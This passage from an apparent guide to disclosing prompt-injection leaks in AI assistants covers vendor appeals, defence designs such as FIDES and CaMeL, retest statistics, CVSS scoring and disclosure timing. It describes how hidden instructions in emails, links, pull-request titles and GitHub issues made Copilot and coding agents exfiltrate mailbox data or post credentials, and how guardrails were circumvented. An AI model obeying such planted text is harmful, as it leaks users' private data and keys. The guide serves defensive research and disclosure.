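The finder can appeal a refusal by replying in the same case, quoting the rule that seems to cover the leak, and asking which exclusion the vendor applied. It helps to ask whether the report went to the wrong team, since AI leaks often don't clearly belong to either the team that handles security flaws or the one that handles model behaviour. This was the deciding issue in Rehberger's case. OpenAI also reopened Uzonyi's report. These two reversals show that a first refusal isn't always final, though nobody has published figures on how often appeals succeed. If a bounty platform runs the program, the finder can ask whether it offers mediation.

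**The report may have gone to the wrong company.** Many assistants run on a model that another company makes. Microsoft, for example, tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. Piao and colleagues note that finders may not know which model a product uses, and recommend that the makers of AI applications either forward these reports or tell finders where to send them. For a data leak, the application's maker is usually the better place to start, because it controls which data the assistant can read and where its answers can send requests.

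If the vendor doesn't respond or the two sides can't agree, the finder can take the case to CERT/CC or a national cyber agency. When Anthropic's models find flaws in other people's software, the company currently aims to contact an outside coordinator if the maintainer hasn't answered the first report within 30 days, and will cut this to 15 days for reports sent from 1 January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). An independent finder could reasonably use the same interval. Mindgard says it waited more than six months before turning to full disclosure.

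A coordinator can reach people at the company whom the finder could not, and a report sent through an official body is harder to dismiss as an attempt to get a bounty. The coordinator can't order the vendor to fix the flaw or pay the finder. The finder should send it the original report, the dated policy and the vendor's refusal, so the coordinator's staff can see what the vendor has already considered.

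## Checking whether a fix closes the leak

When a vendor says it has patched a leak, the finder's original test email probably no longer works, but a stranger may still be able to get the data out. A leak depends on several steps, and a fix may affect only one of them, so the finder should ask what changed before retesting.

Vendors mostly choose among five kinds of fix. They can block the reported text, try to detect injections in general, close the channel through which the data leaves, make the assistant ask the user first, or limit what the assistant may do once it has read untrusted content. Many fixes combine several of these.

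### Blocking the reported text

The quickest fix is a rule that matches a particular phrase, notation or web address in the finder's email. Few legitimate emails match such a narrow rule, so it barely affects users, but an attacker can get around it by changing the email slightly.

Reddy and Gujral report that after EchoLeak, Microsoft began stripping reference-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content. This rule is broader than a block on one email, but the model may still be able to write the same notation without an example to copy. A finder who only resends the original email would not discover this.

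Such a block is a sensible stopgap while engineers build something better. If it is the whole repair, the leak is probably still there.

### Detecting injections in general

A vendor can improve its injection classifier, mark outside text so the model can recognise it, or train the model to ignore instructions in that text. These methods cover attacks nobody has reported yet. They also miss some attacks and block some ordinary mail, and stricter settings block more of it.

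Training has a similar weakness. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a model trained on handwritten attacks may still fail against unfamiliar ones, even in the same scenario. Google therefore trained Gemini on a much wider range of generated attacks.

Developers often test these defences against a fixed list of known injections. The defences do far worse in adaptive tests, where the attacker changes the attack after each failure, as a real attacker would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against most of the published defences it covers, although the original papers had reported rates near zero. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), that study covered twelve defences, and in another study attackers beat all eight defences more than half the time.

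Those attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing a Copilot user lacks, such as access to the model's internals. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated attacker without these advantages, which had a small budget and could see only whether an injection had worked. Even so, a purpose-built classifier that had stopped every attack on the fixed list let through more than a quarter of the new ones. Defences that limited the assistant's actions generally held up better. Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague, such as an instruction to do whatever a message asked.

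### Closing the exit channel

If the chat window can't load images from untrusted servers, it doesn't matter how an email gets the model to write an image link. Ordinary code enforces this kind of rule the same way every time.

One fix is a signed image proxy. The product loads images only through its own server, and only from addresses that have a valid signature and haven't expired. A model can invent an address containing a contract price, but it can't produce the signature. This protection fails if the server signs any address the model writes.

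Reddy and Gujral expected a signed proxy or a strict list of permitted sites to stop EchoLeak's zero-click version. They did not expect labelling outside text to be enough by itself. They ran no experiments to test these expectations, and Copilot's existing list of permitted sites had failed because it included Teams.

Some experimental evidence supports relying on ordinary code to stop leaks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts against nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all leaked their secrets with default safety settings. A filter in application code, which checked each answer before the user received it, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But the models in these tests held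 a few planted secrets, which a filter can presumably search for. A filter on someone's mailbox has no way to identify which sentence is secret, so it has to check where the data is going.

Closing an exit blocks some outside images and links, which most users can live without. The bigger problem is that other exits remain. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* explains that SearchLeak combined three flaws that could do little harm separately. Fixing any one of them would break that chain but leave the other two available for the next chain. For example, ReLeak used Bing after the SearchLeak patch.

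### Asking the user to confirm

The assistant can also pause before a risky action and ask for approval. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack where this could help. OpenAI's automated attacker put a malicious email in the inbox of someone using ChatGPT's browser agent. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. Most people would notice if they were asked to approve that letter.

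However, according to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), users tire of confirmation requests, and attackers can trick them into approving.

To be useful, a request for the user's approval also has to appear before the data is sent, name the destination, and show the data in readable form. An image that loads automatically never triggers such a request. In ShadowLeak, the model encoded the stolen data before sending it, so a user asked to approve the web address would have seen meaningless characters.

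### Limiting what the assistant may do after reading untrusted content

The last kind of repair limits what can happen when an injection fools the model. The simplest versions keep outside mail away from internal documents, or turn off every way of sending data once outside text enters the context. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. With those options on, Copilot may miss relevant information, and an assistant like Maria's is of little use to a buyer if it can't read supplier emails.

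Two designs from 2025 are meant to avoid such a blunt rule by tracking where each piece of data came from. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, and Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL. Both designs build on Willison's 2023 proposal to split the work between a planning model, which decides what to do but doesn't read outside text, and a quarantined model, which reads outside text but has no tools.

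FIDES labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the software combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to summarise the three newest emails and send the summary to her manager, Ben.

1. The planning model sees Maria's request, which is trusted, and descriptions of the available tools.
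2. It asks for the three emails. The software fetches them, labels the text untrusted and takes the readers from the address lines. All three went to both Maria and Ben, so the sets are {Maria, Ben, supplier A}, {Maria, Ben, supplier B} and {Maria, Ben, stranger}. The software stores the text and gives the planning model only a placeholder name for it.
3. The planning model passes the placeholder to the quarantined model and asks for a summary. The stranger's hidden paragraph may tell the quarantined model to look up a contract price, but it has no tool for doing so. The software stores the summary under a second placeholder and labels it untrusted, with the readers {Maria, Ben}.
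4. The planning model asks to send the summary to Ben. Before anything leaves, ordinary code makes two checks. The choice of tool and recipient must rest on trusted text, which it does, because the planning model has seen nothing else. Everyone who will receive the message must also be allowed to read it, and {Ben} is a subset of {Maria, Ben}. The message goes.

If the planning model had read the emails itself, its later decisions would have counted as untrusted. The code would then have blocked the message even if all three emails were harmless. The second check would stop a contract from going to the stranger, because the stranger is not one of its permitted readers.

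CaMeL's planning model writes the whole plan as a short program before anyone opens an email. For Maria's request it would look roughly like this:

```
emails = read_emails(newest=3)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_message(to="Ben", body=summary)
```

Special software runs the program, records which data each result depends on, and checks the vendor's rules before each tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside text may influence which existing branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step.

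These designs could still allow leaks like EchoLeak. Costa and colleagues treat the answer shown to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, though they note that a vendor could check answers too. In Maria's original case, the price leaked through a picture in the answer. The hidden paragraph could still make the quarantined model add such a picture to its summary, with text from the other emails in the picture's address. A vendor that adopts this approach must therefore also treat the displayed answer as a way for data to leak.

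The labels can also be wrong. FIDES identifies an email's readers from its address lines, but someone may have forwarded it to other people. An attacker who can see which tools the assistant uses may also infer a little about the data.

### What tracking costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

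| Environment | Ordinary assistant | Ordinary assistant with the checks | FIDES with the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary assistant and none against either version with the checks. The checks sharply reduced task completion, with the simple average of the four rows falling from 84% to 50%. The researchers report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic assistant, but that comparison is with the middle column.

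Some of the loss is unavoidable because many banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and do what it says, which the checks forbid. The rest comes from the model handling placeholders badly, and better models handle them better. With OpenAI's o1, completion of the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

CaMeL also reduces task completion by less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried it on industrial maintenance tasks, using systems in which several agents share the work. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

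Small models do much worse. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 openly available models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the assistants completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without CaMeL, and processed more than three times as much text. With one model, 68% of the programs failed to run.

A vendor can also adopt such a design and still leave a vulnerability. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave every agent in a system its own CaMeL protection, and up to 0.5% of attacks still worked on two of the five models. In each successful attack, one agent had pasted outside text into its instructions to another agent, which treated the text as coming from its user. The attacks stopped once agents passed such text separately from instructions.

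*INFUSE* (2026) reports weaker results for agents that type commands into a computer. Neither a CaMeL-style control nor Progent, which checks each action against a list of permissions, clearly reduced successful attacks. Progent also cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations of the two defenses. Progent had done well in adaptive tests by Ma and colleagues, but Xu and colleagues found that attacks got past it on 14 of their 15 models. They attribute this to the assistant's own model writing the permissions.

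*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that checks every tool call just before it runs. It reports a smaller loss in completed tasks, at most three percentage points. However, its security proof covers a stricter version than the one tested, which can restore some actions after one of its checks has blocked them.

### Can vendors eliminate prompt injection?

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that firm guarantees are hard to give. It described a continuing cycle in which an automated attacker finds new attacks and the company retrains its model on them. Google's Gavish, quoted earlier, takes much the same view.

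Microsoft's researchers agree in the FIDES paper that filters and model training can't give strong assurance, but they argue that ordinary code can still guarantee that certain actions never follow from untrusted text. This is consistent with the other two companies' positions, because the software around a model can prevent the worst results even if the model still follows strangers' instructions.

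The newest models resist injection far better than older ones. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested 949 attacks on each model without CaMeL. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune, because their attacks did not adapt and a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model it included. Gray Swan's December figures are consistent with this.

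### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the finder repeats the original test 20 times after the fix and nothing leaks. If the attack still works with probability p on each attempt, the chance of 20 clean trials is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

So the attack could still work up to about 14% of the time. The Wilson interval, used earlier for the first proof, gives a slightly higher limit of 16% because it allows for error in both directions.

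For larger numbers of clean trials, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. A hundred clean trials bring it down to about 3%, and getting it below 1% takes 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. The adaptive attacks on PACE failed in all 30 trials, which is still consistent with a success rate of nearly 10%.

Twenty trials can still show that something changed. If the attack worked 35% of the time before the fix, and the fix did nothing, the chance of 20 failed attacks in a row is about 1 in 5,500. If the attack worked only 5% of the time, that chance is 36%, so 20 failed attacks are weak evidence of a change.

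A finder may not be able to run 300 trials without breaking the vendor's rules on automated traffic, but the vendor can. The finder can reasonably ask the vendor how many trials it ran and how many of them leaked data.

A trial counts only if the assistant read the email, because the absence of a leak may otherwise just mean that the search didn't retrieve it. The finder can check this by putting a harmless fact in the email and seeing whether the summary mentions it. The assistant must also still do its job. Xu and colleagues tested a defence that blocked every attack in tests on four models, but the assistants using it completed fewer than 10% of their tasks.

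### Varying the wording and the exit

Testing one attack email 300 times without a leak provides evidence only about that email. If the vendor blocked one of its phrases, all 300 attempts will fail for the same reason, and a reworded version may work on the first try, as Rahman and Kim's results suggest.

It is better to spread the trials over many wordings, for example 30 wordings with ten trials each. These 300 trials are not independent, because trials of the same wording tend to succeed or fail together. If none of the 30 wordings ever works, a cautious estimate is that up to about 10% of similar wordings could still work. Even this estimate may understate the risk, because a real attacker keeps searching for a wording that works instead of picking wordings at random.

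The finder should also test the exits separately from the injection, because if a classifier catches the test email, the result won't show whether an exit is still open. In a test account, the finder can directly ask the assistant for an answer containing a picture whose address points to the finder's own server and includes a planted string. If the string reaches the server, that exit is open, and the next injection that gets past the classifier can use it. The context should include a harmless outside email during this test, because some products restrict the assistant only after it has read untrusted content.

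Exits usually behave the same way every time, so each one needs only a few trials. The finder should try every exit in the original trace, including those the finished attack didn't use, and any feature added since. For Copilot, that means links and pictures in each notation, generated files, and code execution.

### A checklist for accepting a fix

- The vendor has said which step of the leak it changed, and the change does more than block the reported text.
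- If the repair is a classifier or a retrained model, the vendor has tested it against attackers who adapt, and has given the number of attempts and successes.
- At least one part of the repair is ordinary code that works the same way however an attacker words the email.
- Every exit in the original trace is closed, and so are the relays on the list of permitted sites.
- Any request for confirmation appears before the data leaves and shows the destination and the data in readable form.
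- If the repair limits what the assistant may do, engineers or fixed code set the limits, and they cover the displayed answer and text that passes between agents.
- The retest used many wordings, and the assistant read the email in every trial that counted.
- The number of clean trials matches the claim: about 300 for a rate below 1%, spread over many wordings.
- The assistant still handles the ordinary request that used to trigger the leak.
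- The vendor has looked for the same flaw in its other products that share the repaired component.

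## Scoring, recording and publishing the flaw

By mid-June 2026, published ratings of SearchLeak, the one-click flaw that Varonis had found in Copilot's search, included 6.5, 7.5, "critical" and "10/10 critical". Microsoft had already fixed it. Customers use such ratings to decide which flaws to deal with first, and a finder who thinks a rating is wrong needs to know where it came from.

The attack began with a link to Copilot's search page, at a genuine Microsoft address, that carried a search query. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) showed that Copilot treated the query as instructions. When a victim clicked the link, Copilot searched their mailbox without any further input or approval and put what it found, such as the subject line of an email, into the address of an image. The browser requested the image before Copilot's guardrail could neutralise it, and Bing passed the request on to the attacker's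 server. Subject lines often contain login codes, so one could be enough to break into another account.

### How CVSS turns a leak into a number

All the scores below use version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has eight basic settings. Vendors publish their choices as a line of abbreviations called a vector, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The table shows the settings for SearchLeak and EchoLeak, with the standard's weight for each choice in brackets. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US agency NIST, publishes its own scores alongside those of vendors.

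| Setting | SearchLeak, Microsoft | SearchLeak, NVD | EchoLeak, Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (where the attacker can be) | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None (0.85) | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User interaction | **Required (0.62)** | **None (0.85)** | None (0.85) |
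| Scope (whether the damage crosses a security boundary) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed |
| Loss of confidentiality | High (0.56) | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Loss of integrity (data altered) | None (0) | None (0) | Low (0.22) |
| Loss of availability (service interrupted) | None (0) | None (0) | None (0) |
| Score | 6.5 | 7.5 | 9.3 |

The first four settings measure how easy the attack is. For Microsoft's SearchLeak vector, published in Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the sum is:

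exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

The last three measure the damage. If the scope is unchanged, the formula is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)(1 − 0)] = 3.595

The two parts add up to 6.430. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 6.5. In NVD's vector, the user-interaction value is 0.85 instead of 0.62. That change alone raises exploitability to 3.887 and the total to 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5.

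Microsoft was right about that setting, because the attack fails if nobody opens the link. NVD's analysts probably had no way of knowing this. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2026), a comparison dated 11 June, gives "User Interaction not identified" as the reason for the higher score. Microsoft's public description was a single sentence about command injection that did not mention a click, and Varonis did not publish the details until 15 June.

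The same comparison lists 40 Microsoft flaws on which the two scorers disagreed about at least one setting. For five of them, including SearchLeak, Microsoft had set user interaction to Required and NIST changed it to None, for the same reason each time. A vendor could prevent this kind of disagreement by adding one sentence on what the victim has to do.

### Why EchoLeak scored 9.3

Microsoft chose Changed for EchoLeak's scope, so the formula is different. The combined damage is 1 − (0.44 × 0.78) = 0.6568, and the rest follows from it:

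impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.293, which rounds up to 9.3

It would be easy to read the gap between 9.3 and 6.5 as the difference between zero-click and one-click. The click explains less than half of it. Starting from EchoLeak's vector and changing one setting at a time gives:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| EchoLeak as Microsoft scored it | 9.3 |
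| Integrity loss lowered from Low to None | 8.6 |
| A click required as well | 7.4 |
| Scope unchanged as well, which is SearchLeak's vector | 6.5 |

The other two changes are hard to justify from what the finders described. In both attacks, a flaw in Copilot exposed mail and files that belong to other parts of Microsoft 365, and the attacker controlled part of Copilot's answer. Neither record includes a reason for the difference in scope. Scope is also the setting Microsoft and NIST disagreed about most often, in 23 of the 40 cases and in both directions.

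The EchoLeak entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows that NVD gave both leaks the same vector and score of 7.5. A customer who sorted by NVD's scores would have seen no difference between the leak that needed a click and the one that didn't. Microsoft's scores for the two were 2.8 points apart.

A one-click flaw can still score high. Varonis found another, CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), by asking Copilot why it refused certain requests and using its explanations to work round the guardrails. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, one click on a crafted link ran the attacker's prompt, which could reach the victim's Gmail, Google Drive and calendar if the victim had connected them. Another part of the attack planted instructions in Copilot's permanent memory through a web page the victim asked it to summarise,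 and those instructions survived a password change. Microsoft scored CoSnitch 8.8. A one-click attack gets that score under the formula when all three kinds of damage are High and the scope is unchanged.

A finder who disputes a score should name the setting that is wrong and the step in the attack that proves it. If Microsoft had set SearchLeak's scope to Changed, for example, the score would have been 7.4.

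### The word "critical"

A CVSS score of 6.5 is "medium", but Microsoft labelled SearchLeak "Critical". The Next Web explains that this label comes from Microsoft's own severity system. Taler repeated it as a "max severity rating of critical", and TechRadar turned it into "10/10 critical", a score that neither Microsoft nor NVD gave.

Like SearchLeak, two Copilot flaws that Microsoft fixed in March 2026 were labelled critical despite medium scores of 5.3 and 6.5, according to Security.NL's *Microsoft dicht weer kritieke Copilot-lekken die datadiefstal mogelijk maakten*. Microsoft's severity table for AI flaws doesn't explain SearchLeak's label either, because SearchLeak needed a click and the table rates prompt injections that need one as Important.

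Microsoft's rule on which cloud flaws get a public record may be part of the explanation. In June 2024 the company announced that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. If only critical flaws qualify, every flaw recorded under the rule would be labeled critical, whatever its CVSS score, and some less serious Copilot flaws would never be made public.

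### What the score leaves out

CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works. The closest is attack complexity, which is either Low or High. An injection that succeeds every time and one that succeeds 35% of the time may both count as Low. If a scorer rated the second one High, the score for a zero-click leak like the one NVD described would drop from 7.5 to 5.9. That seems too large a reduction for an attack that anyone can repeat by sending another email.

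The score also doesn't depend on how often the victim does whatever triggers the leak. Microsoft set user interaction to None for EchoLeak, although the victim had to ask Copilot a question. That is reasonable, since Copilot is meant to be asked questions, but it gives a leak triggered by "summarise my unread mail" the same rating as one triggered by a question about a single supplier. CVSS version 4.0, released in 2023, divides user interaction into None, Passive and Active. Passive, which covers limited and unwitting participation by the victim, probably fits most zero-click leaks better than None.

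The confidentiality setting also has only three values. A leak of one user's entire mailbox rates High, and a leak of a single email title could rate High too if the title contained a password-reset code.

CISA's separate assessment, known as SSVC, covers some of what NVD's scores leave out, including whether an attacker could automate the attack and how much control it gives. CISA rated EchoLeak "automatable" with "total" impact. It rated SearchLeak "not automatable" with "partial" impact, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026). These ratings separate the two cases more sensibly than NVD's identical scores do.

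A third system, EPSS, estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In November 2026 its estimate for EchoLeak was about 7%, higher than for 94% of known flaws, although Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak on its own servers eighteen months earlier and any attempt would have failed. EPSS was designed for installed software, which some people never update, so its estimates mean little for a service that the vendor has fixed for everyone.

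Finders can fill most of these gaps with details from their private report, namely the success rate, the trigger and the kinds of data at risk.

### Why a flaw fixed on the vendor's servers may get no CVE

The CVE list began in 1999 as a common set of names, so that different security tools could refer to the same flaw. Its typical user is an administrator who needs to know which software to update. When a vendor repairs an assistant on its own servers, the administrator has nothing to update, and the vendor can argue that a record would only add to an already large number. Microsoft released fixes for more than 570 flaws on one day in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI-driven bug hunting fuels record Microsoft Patch Tuesday* (2026).

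Software can easily filter out records that require no action from customers. GCVE's entry for EchoLeak carries the tag "exclusively hosted service", and Microsoft's SearchLeak record has a field showing that customers don't need to do anything. Microsoft says the record's purpose is "to provide further transparency".

Customers may also need to act, even if they can't install a fix. Taler advises security teams to look for Copilot search links with long encoded queries. A company that keeps old mail and web logs could search them for such links to find out whether anyone had attacked it before 4 June, but it wouldn't know to do so without a public account of the flaw. If an attacker did obtain personal data, the company might have to tell the people affected.

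Microsoft's two records show how little a CVE record can contain. Both are titled "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", and their one-sentence descriptions are almost identical, but they classify the weakness under different codes. Neither gives the dates during which the service was vulnerable, the kinds of data at risk or the request that triggered the leak. Customers learned those details from the finders.

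The ReLeak records contained even less. When Cato published on 3 December 2026, only CVE-2026-78501, the code-interpreter route, had public details, including Microsoft's score of 8.6. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the identifiers for the Bing and generated-file routes were still "reserved", meaning the numbers had been assigned but the records had not been published. Microsoft had fixed those two flaws 18 and 22 days earlier. It may well fill in the records later, but customers who looked up those two numbers that day found no details.

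A missing record hurts others besides customers. Makers of other assistants can't check whether their products have the same weakness, and buyers comparing two products may prefer the vendor that hides its flaws because it appears to have fewer. Whoever found the flaw also loses public proof of their work.

### Coding agents hijacked through GitHub

In April 2026 a case came to light in which customers did need to act, and the vendors still issued no CVEs. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how Aonan Guan, a security researcher, took control of three AI agents that help programmers on GitHub, where many software projects keep their code. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and the Copilot agent of GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Each agent reads text that other people write on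 a project's pages, and each had access to keys or tokens, which work like passwords for software.

Guan put his instructions for Anthropic's agent in the title of a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. Instead of checking the change for security flaws, the agent ran the commands and posted the results, including credentials, in a public review comment. For Google's agent, he added a fake "trusted content" section to an issue, a page where people report bugs or ask for features, and the agent posted its own key as a comment. He hid the instructions for GitHub's agent in a part of an issue that the agent reads but people don't see on the page. They took effect when a developer assigned the issue to the agent, which is the product's intended use.

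The first two attacks leaked data through the comment section of the page the attacker had written on. The attacker needed no server or image, and a network monitor would have detected nothing unusual.

Anthropic received the report through HackerOne in October 2025. It asked whether the method could also steal GitHub tokens, and Guan confirmed that it could. In November Anthropic raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100. GitHub first called his finding a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", then paid $500 in March. Google paid an undisclosed amount. Anthropic added to the "security considerations" in its documentation, but none of the three companies published an advisory or a CVE.

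The usual argument for skipping the CVE fails for these tools because projects can stay on one version for months. The Next Web points out that the projects' owners may never learn that the version is unsafe. Without a CVE, vulnerability scanners won't flag it, because they compare installed versions with the CVE list.

The existing CVE system could have handled Guan's findings. The Next Web partly excuses the vendors, arguing that the industry has no established way to disclose such flaws because they come from how models behave and the available fixes are incomplete. But a CVE record doesn't require a complete fix. It can list every version as affected and describe what reduces the risk. Microsoft had issued a CVE for EchoLeak the year before, and The Next Web's article reports three CVEs for another Anthropic tool, a connector to the version-control program Git.

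The article also says that attackers are already exploiting such flaws. Its example of real losses is an AI purchasing agent that approved $5 million in fraudulent orders because attackers had altered its memory. That was a different kind of attack, so it doesn't show that anyone but Guan used his methods.

### How long four leaks took

The table gives the dates for EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak. Where a source gives only a month or a period, the number of days is a range. "Early August" in the ShadowLeak row means the first ten days of the month.

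| Leak | Reported | Fixed | Details published | Days from report to fix | Days from fix to publication | Days from report to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 90–150 | 11–41 | 131–161 |
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | 18 September 2025 | 44–53 | 39–48 | 92 |
| SearchLeak | Not public | 4 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | Unknown | 11 | Unknown |
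| ReLeak, code interpreter | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 28–50 | 77 | 105–127 |
| ReLeak, generated files | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 83–105 | 22 | 105–127 |
| ReLeak, Bing image | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 87–109 | 18 | 105–127 |

The ReLeak rows give wide date ranges because Simonovich and his colleagues reported the three flaws over about three weeks, and the public accounts don't say which day each one was reported. Security.NL's *Microsoft 365 Copilot-lek maakte via één click diefstal e-mails mogelijk* gives 4 June as the date of the SearchLeak fix. Microsoft's record from that day describes the fix as already complete, so it may have been made a little earlier.

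Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, made it common for researchers to give vendors 90 days before publishing. The fixes for ShadowLeak and ReLeak's code-interpreter route came well within that period. The other two ReLeak fixes took between 83 and 109 days, so each may have met the deadline or missed it by up to 19 days. EchoLeak's fix met it only if Aim reported the flaw on January 31 and Microsoft fixed it on May 1. CERT/CC's default deadline is 45 days. The fixes for ShadowLeak and the code-interpreter route may have met it, but the others did not.

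A vendor should be able to fix a hosted assistant faster than installed software, because it can change its own servers without waiting for customers to update. Fixing EchoLeak still took Microsoft nearly five months, which Gruss, of Aim, called "on the very high side". Kundu reports in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* that Microsoft had a quick fix by April 2025 but found further flaws in May, and that its first attempts to block the attack's routes failed. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April, 63 days before it published the record.

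Researchers have less reason to delay publishing once a vendor has fixed a hosted service. With installed software, they often hold back the details for a few weeks so that customers can update. Copilot's customers had nothing to update, but Cato published 77 days after ReLeak's code-interpreter route was fixed. Cato may have had a good reason to wait, since the other two routes were still open for most of that time and all three relied on the same kind of email.

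### The case for waiting, and the case against

Supporters of coordinated disclosure argue that publishing early helps attackers more than users. An attacker can use a published injection within minutes, while a user of a hosted assistant can do little except stop using it or disconnect a mailbox. AI has strengthened this argument. Microsoft now advises customers to start installing Windows updates in under three days, because a delay of a couple of weeks is "ample time for attackers using AI to find and exploit known security gaps". Attackers who can work that fast from a patch can work at least as fast from a published attack.

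Researchers can also publish part of what they found while coordinating with the vendor. In July 2026 Stephen Fewer of the security company Rapid7 published details of one of two flaws that together let an attacker take over a Microsoft SharePoint server. Microsoft had already patched that flaw. Rapid7 withheld the details of the second because Microsoft planned to patch it in August. This showed customers that they had reason to patch quickly without giving attackers the whole chain.

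People who favour full disclosure reply that a vendor with no deadline has little reason to hurry, and that users can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. An attacker may already know about the flaw. Mindgard waited more than six months for Cursor and got a public explanation only after it published. Some researchers don't wait at all. One known as Nightmare Eclipse published attack code for an unpatched Windows flaw in July 2026.

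A deadline solves much of this while preserving coordination, since it gives the vendor time to work, but not unlimited time. Deadlines need some flexibility. If a researcher had published EchoLeak on day 90, while Microsoft's attempts to block it were still failing, every Copilot customer with an email address would have been exposed. But if researchers always grant more time, the deadline no longer puts pressure on the vendor.

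Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, makes a different argument in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, a post on his site, mbgsec. He thinks prompt injection can't be fixed. If a vendor blocks one prompt, somebody will find another, often on the same day. When the vendor announces that it has "fixed" the vulnerability, customers relax, although the danger has hardly changed. He says a successful injection shows how much power the vendor chose to give an agent, and customers need to see such demonstrations to decide whether they accept the risk.

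He proposes treating injections like malware. When a new virus appears, security companies publish its hash, a short code that identifies the file, so that everyone can block it, rather than reporting the virus privately to Microsoft and waiting for a patch. He would keep private reporting for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which the vendor can repair.

Bargury is right about the word "fixed". Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it had fully dealt with EchoLeak, and the following year the same team got into Copilot with another email worded as ordinary business. Keeping the exact wording of the 2025 email secret would probably not have protected anyone for long.

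The comparison with malware works less well. A hash lets other people recognise a virus without giving them the virus, but a published prompt is itself the attack, and there is no equivalent of a hash for a sentence that an attacker can rephrase. Customers of a hosted assistant usually can't add phrases to the vendor's classifier, so they couldn't use a published prompt as they use a list of hashes. Publishing the exact wording also helps attackers, because a reworded version may fail.

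The leaks in the table also involved mistakes that vendors could repair, the kind for which Bargury accepts private reporting. EchoLeak depended on a Teams service that fetched any address, SearchLeak on the timing of a guardrail, and ShadowLeak on a tool that could open any web page. His argument applies best to reports that show only that the model followed a newly worded instruction, which vendors tend to reject.

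A finder can follow both lines of reasoning by publishing some parts of a report before others. The finder can say early that outside email can steer a particular assistant, because the vendor can't fully fix that and customers should take it into account. The finder can withhold the working attack text and the open exit channel until the vendor closes the channel or the deadline passes. Adversa did roughly this with Grok in August 2026, when it described an unfixed leak but left out the attack text, so users could avoid asking Grok to summarise pages they didn't trust.

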